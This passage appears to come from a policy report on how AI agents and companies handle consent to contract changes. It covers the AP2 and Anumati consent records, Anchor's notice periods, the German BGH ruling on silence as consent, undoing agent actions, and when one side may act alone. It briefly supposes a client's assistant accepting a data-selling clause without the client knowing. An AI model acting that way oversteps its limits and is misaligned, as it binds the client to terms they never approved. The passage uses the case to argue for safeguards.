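A company that knows the client will pay up to $55 has little reason to offer $52. AP2 helps prevent this because the merchant signs its price before the agent presents the mandates, but the agent must also avoid mentioning the $55 limit while it negotiates.

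Advance consent probably fails most often because people forget what they agreed to or their plans change. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and notifications even when the agent acts alone. Zhang and Xu argue that permission should cover one task, that users should be able to end it without closing the account, and that high-risk actions need separate confirmation. These rules are sensible because if a client sets limits in March and decides in May to move out, the March limits are a poor guide to what the client wants in June.

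### Consent that goes out of date

The other side's terms can change too. A client's assistant might accept a broadband company's terms in March, and the company might add a clause in June that lets it sell browsing data. *Anumati*, which Ravi Kiran Kadaboina proposed in April 2026, is a way to record which version of a service's terms an agent accepted.

The service publishes each version of its terms as a list of clauses, with a hash of the whole document. Before using the service, the agent must record whether it understood each clause and whether it disputes it. The record names the exact version and links to the agent's previous record. If the agent disputes a clause, the service blocks only the functions that the clause governs.

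Three events can require a new record:

- The service publishes new terms. A clause whose meaning has changed gets a new identifier, so the agent can find what is different.
- The agent's model, tools or settings change, because a different model might interpret the same clause differently.
- The agent starts acting for a different person.

Kadaboina wrote code that checks the hashes and the links between records, along with 35 unit tests. He also ran a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of events within set bounds. With up to three changes of terms and two changes to the agent, it found no sequence in which an agent used a service without a consent record or kept using the service after the agent had changed.

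In a demonstration with two working agents, the system blocked a request to profile customers' behaviour and allowed a statistical analysis. The terms stayed the same throughout, so the evidence that renewal works comes mainly from the model checker.

The proposal has some admitted gaps. The service can't verify what the agent reports about its own understanding and configuration. There is no grace period, so new terms can interrupt a long task. The code doesn't yet verify signatures.

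A bigger problem for bilateral consent is that the agent can renew the consent itself. The client's assistant could accept the clause on browsing data without the client knowing, and the records would show nothing wrong. An assistant should renew consent only when the changed clauses stay within limits the client has set, and otherwise ask the client.

Asking clients to agree to a change doesn't guarantee that they will read it, either. Kadaboina once built a similar system for human users at a consumer technology company, and the median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. Showing clients only the clause that changed would probably help.

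### Notice with an objection period

The billing product Anchor lets a firm change an agreement without the client's fresh approval. Anchor's *How to edit an agreement* explains that a firm that turns on automatic approval chooses a notice period, which becomes a clause in the proposal the client receives. When the firm later edits the agreement, the client gets an email and a counter shows the time left. If the client does nothing in that time, the change takes effect. By contrast, Zoho's *Amending a Contract* says that amendments made in its contract software take effect only after both parties sign.

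Anchor has a similar setting for charges outside the original agreement. According to Anchor's *Automatically approve out-of-scope charges*, a client who objects can choose "Disable Auto-Approval", which holds the payment until the client approves it. This handles objections well because the client can stop the payment with one click.

Other parts of the design are weaker. Shortening the notice period for invoices requires the client's approval, but Anchor also says that every change to an agreement can go through automatically. A firm might therefore be able to shorten the period if the client doesn't respond. Changes to the terms of service require only an email, not approval. A firm could try to add an exit fee that way, though a court might well refuse to enforce it.

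#### What silence shows

Suppose a company notifies 1,000 clients of a change. Of these, 600 never read the notice, 300 read it and are happy with the change, and 100 read it and object. The company sees 900 silent clients and a 10% objection rate, but only a third of the silent clients have actually agreed. If the 600 who didn't read the notice would have objected at the same rate as those who did, another 150 clients would have refused.

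Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2021), held that a clause in Postbank's standard terms was invalid for consumers. The clause let the bank propose changes two months before they took effect and treated customers who didn't refuse as having consented. The court pointed out that a customer may stay silent out of lethargy, lack of interest, confusion, illness or actual agreement, and that the clause treated the silence as consent in every case.

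The court objected mainly to the clause's breadth. It covered any change, including ones so large that they amounted to a new contract, which requires an actual agreement. The right to close the account for free didn't make the clause valid, because it didn't help customers who wanted to stay. A narrower clause might still be valid. PayTechLaw's *Fee and contract amendment clauses in bank GTCs invalid* notes that the court didn't decide whether such clauses can bind business customers.

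#### Who bears the risk of an unread message

When a change needs approval, an unread message leaves everything as it was, so the side that wanted the change bears the risk of the message going unread. The recipient bears that risk if the change takes effect unless they object within a set period. The company should usually bear it, because a company that wants a change can send a reminder or phone the client, whereas a client can't act on a message they haven't seen. For the same reason, a notice that bounces should pause the objection period.

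Relying on silence can also be risky for the company. After the German ruling, the fees customers had originally agreed to still applied, and customers began demanding refunds, according to PwC Legal. In *Decision of the German Federal Court of Justice* (2021), BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, told banks to comply without delay.

Notice with an objection period is enough when the contract named this kind of change in advance, the possible loss is small, and the client can easily refuse and keep the old terms. Moving the billing date from the 1st to the 5th would qualify. A client's assistant could make notices more useful by reading all of them and objecting to any change outside the client's limits.

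An objection period is unnecessary when a change can only help the recipient. Deel, which makes software for managing employment contracts, gives the example of an increase in a German employee's holiday allowance. That change takes effect immediately, whereas an amendment that needs Deel's review doesn't take effect until the employee signs it.

### Acting first, with a right to reverse

A company can also make a change immediately and let the client reverse it. This is reasonable if reversing it puts everything back as it was, the client knows the deadline, and the change does no harm in the meantime.

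Suppose the agent doubles a client's broadband speed for 30 days at no charge, then restores the old speed unless the client asks to keep the faster one. A client who misses the email about the change loses nothing. If the faster plan instead became permanent at $70 a month on day 31 unless the client objected, this would be notice with an objection period, whatever the company called it.

A 14-day right to reverse the 24-month plan can't replace the client's agreement, because a client who notices on day 15 is stuck with the $200 fee. EU consumers usually have 14 days to withdraw from a contract made online, but that right is in addition to the requirement that they agree to it. A right to reverse is also not enough when the agent changes the bank account for refunds, since the money could be gone within an hour.

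#### Checking that the undo works

Waghmare and Sufi would let an agent act first and notify afterwards only if the old state can be restored exactly. If the agent can only compensate for the change, for example with a refund, it should ask first or stay within a budget that someone approved in advance. If restoring the old state depends on a saved copy, the software must confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts.

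Their database experiments suggest a useful safeguard for billing. The software restored the old value only if the current value was still the one the agent had written, so it did not overwrite later changes. A broadband company could likewise restore the $60 price only if the account still shows $52, and otherwise leave the decision to a person.

Effects outside the company's own database are harder to undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, notes that payments and messages often can't literally be undone. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back. Those are mostly research works, so the figure is weak evidence about commercial billing systems, but a company shouldn't assume that its agent software can undo its changes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Planarian, which records a compensating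 action for each change it makes elsewhere. This approach works only if such an action exists and succeeds.

Restoring old data can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. After a client reverses a switch, their earlier approval has to stay marked as used, or the agent could use it to switch them again.

The deadline should run from when the client receives the notice, and a request sent before the deadline should count even if the company takes two days to act on it.

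### When one side may act alone

Waiting for both sides to agree would sometimes defeat the purpose of the change. Little research covers these exceptions for AI agents, so the rules below are suggestions, and the time limits are judgement calls.

| Case | Who may act alone | For how long | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account is under attack | The company, its agent or any account holder | 24 hours, after which an employee decides whether to extend the freeze | A message to the contact details on file before the attack, and an identity check before anyone lifts the freeze |
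| The company made an error against the client | The company, or its agent within its refund limit | Permanently | A message with the old amount, the new amount and the agreed term that the correction restores |
| A law requires the change | The company | As long as the law requires it | A notice that names the law, in advance where possible |
| The client has a right to cancel | The client, or an agent the client has authorised | Permanently, from the date the contract allows | A confirmation, a final bill and a short period in which the client can undo it |

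A freeze should stop payouts, password resets and contract changes but leave the broadband on. Otherwise the company could cut off a client on suspicion alone. The freeze shouldn't end automatically after 24 hours, because a thief could wait that long. But an employee has to review it, or a mistaken freeze could last for months.

**Corrections.** This exception covers only errors that disadvantaged the client. Suppose the company finds that it charged $52 a month for six months when the price in its records was $60. Collecting the missing $48 would favour the company, and the client may remember an agent promising a discount. The company should send its claim and give the client time to dispute it before taking any money. The software should also require every correction to cite the agreed term it restores, because a company could otherwise label a price rise a correction.

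**Legal changes.** Under a sample clause on Law Insider, a collection of contract language, changes required by federal or state law automatically become part of the contract on the date the law sets. This is reasonable, but the clause should cover only what the law requires. If a new 3% tax adds $1.80 to a $60 bill and the company raises the bill to $65, the other $3.20 is an ordinary price rise.

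**Cancellations.** The company may check who is cancelling, and whether an assistant has the client's authority, but it shouldn't ask for a reason or hold the request for a manager. It can offer the $52 plan once, as long as the cancellation goes ahead unless the client accepts. An assistant might misread "cancel the trial" and cancel everything, so the company could give the client seven days to restore the old plan at the old price.

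### Choosing the lightest arrangement

For each side that has to agree, the company should read the table below from the top and use the first row that fits. With the 24-month plan, the company may already have given standing consent while the client still needs to answer. If the law requires a particular kind of consent, such as verified authorisation for switching a landline, that requirement takes priority over the table.

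| Does this describe the change? | Lightest sufficient arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an answer would let an attacker do more damage | Act alone for a short, fixed time, then notify and review | Freezing payouts |
| It only carries out a right or duty that the contract or the law already sets out | Act alone and notify | Cancelling a monthly plan, refunding a duplicate charge |
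| A current standing consent covers every term that changes | Act within the limits and send a receipt | The $54 plan with no commitment |
| It can be fully reversed, does no harm in the meantime, and ends by itself unless the party asks to keep it | Act first, with a right to reverse | A free 30-day speed increase |
| The contract named this kind of change, the possible loss is small, and the party can refuse and keep the old terms | Notice with an objection period | Moving the billing date by four days |
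| None of the above | Fresh agreement before the change | The 24-month plan, for a client who has set no limits that cover it |
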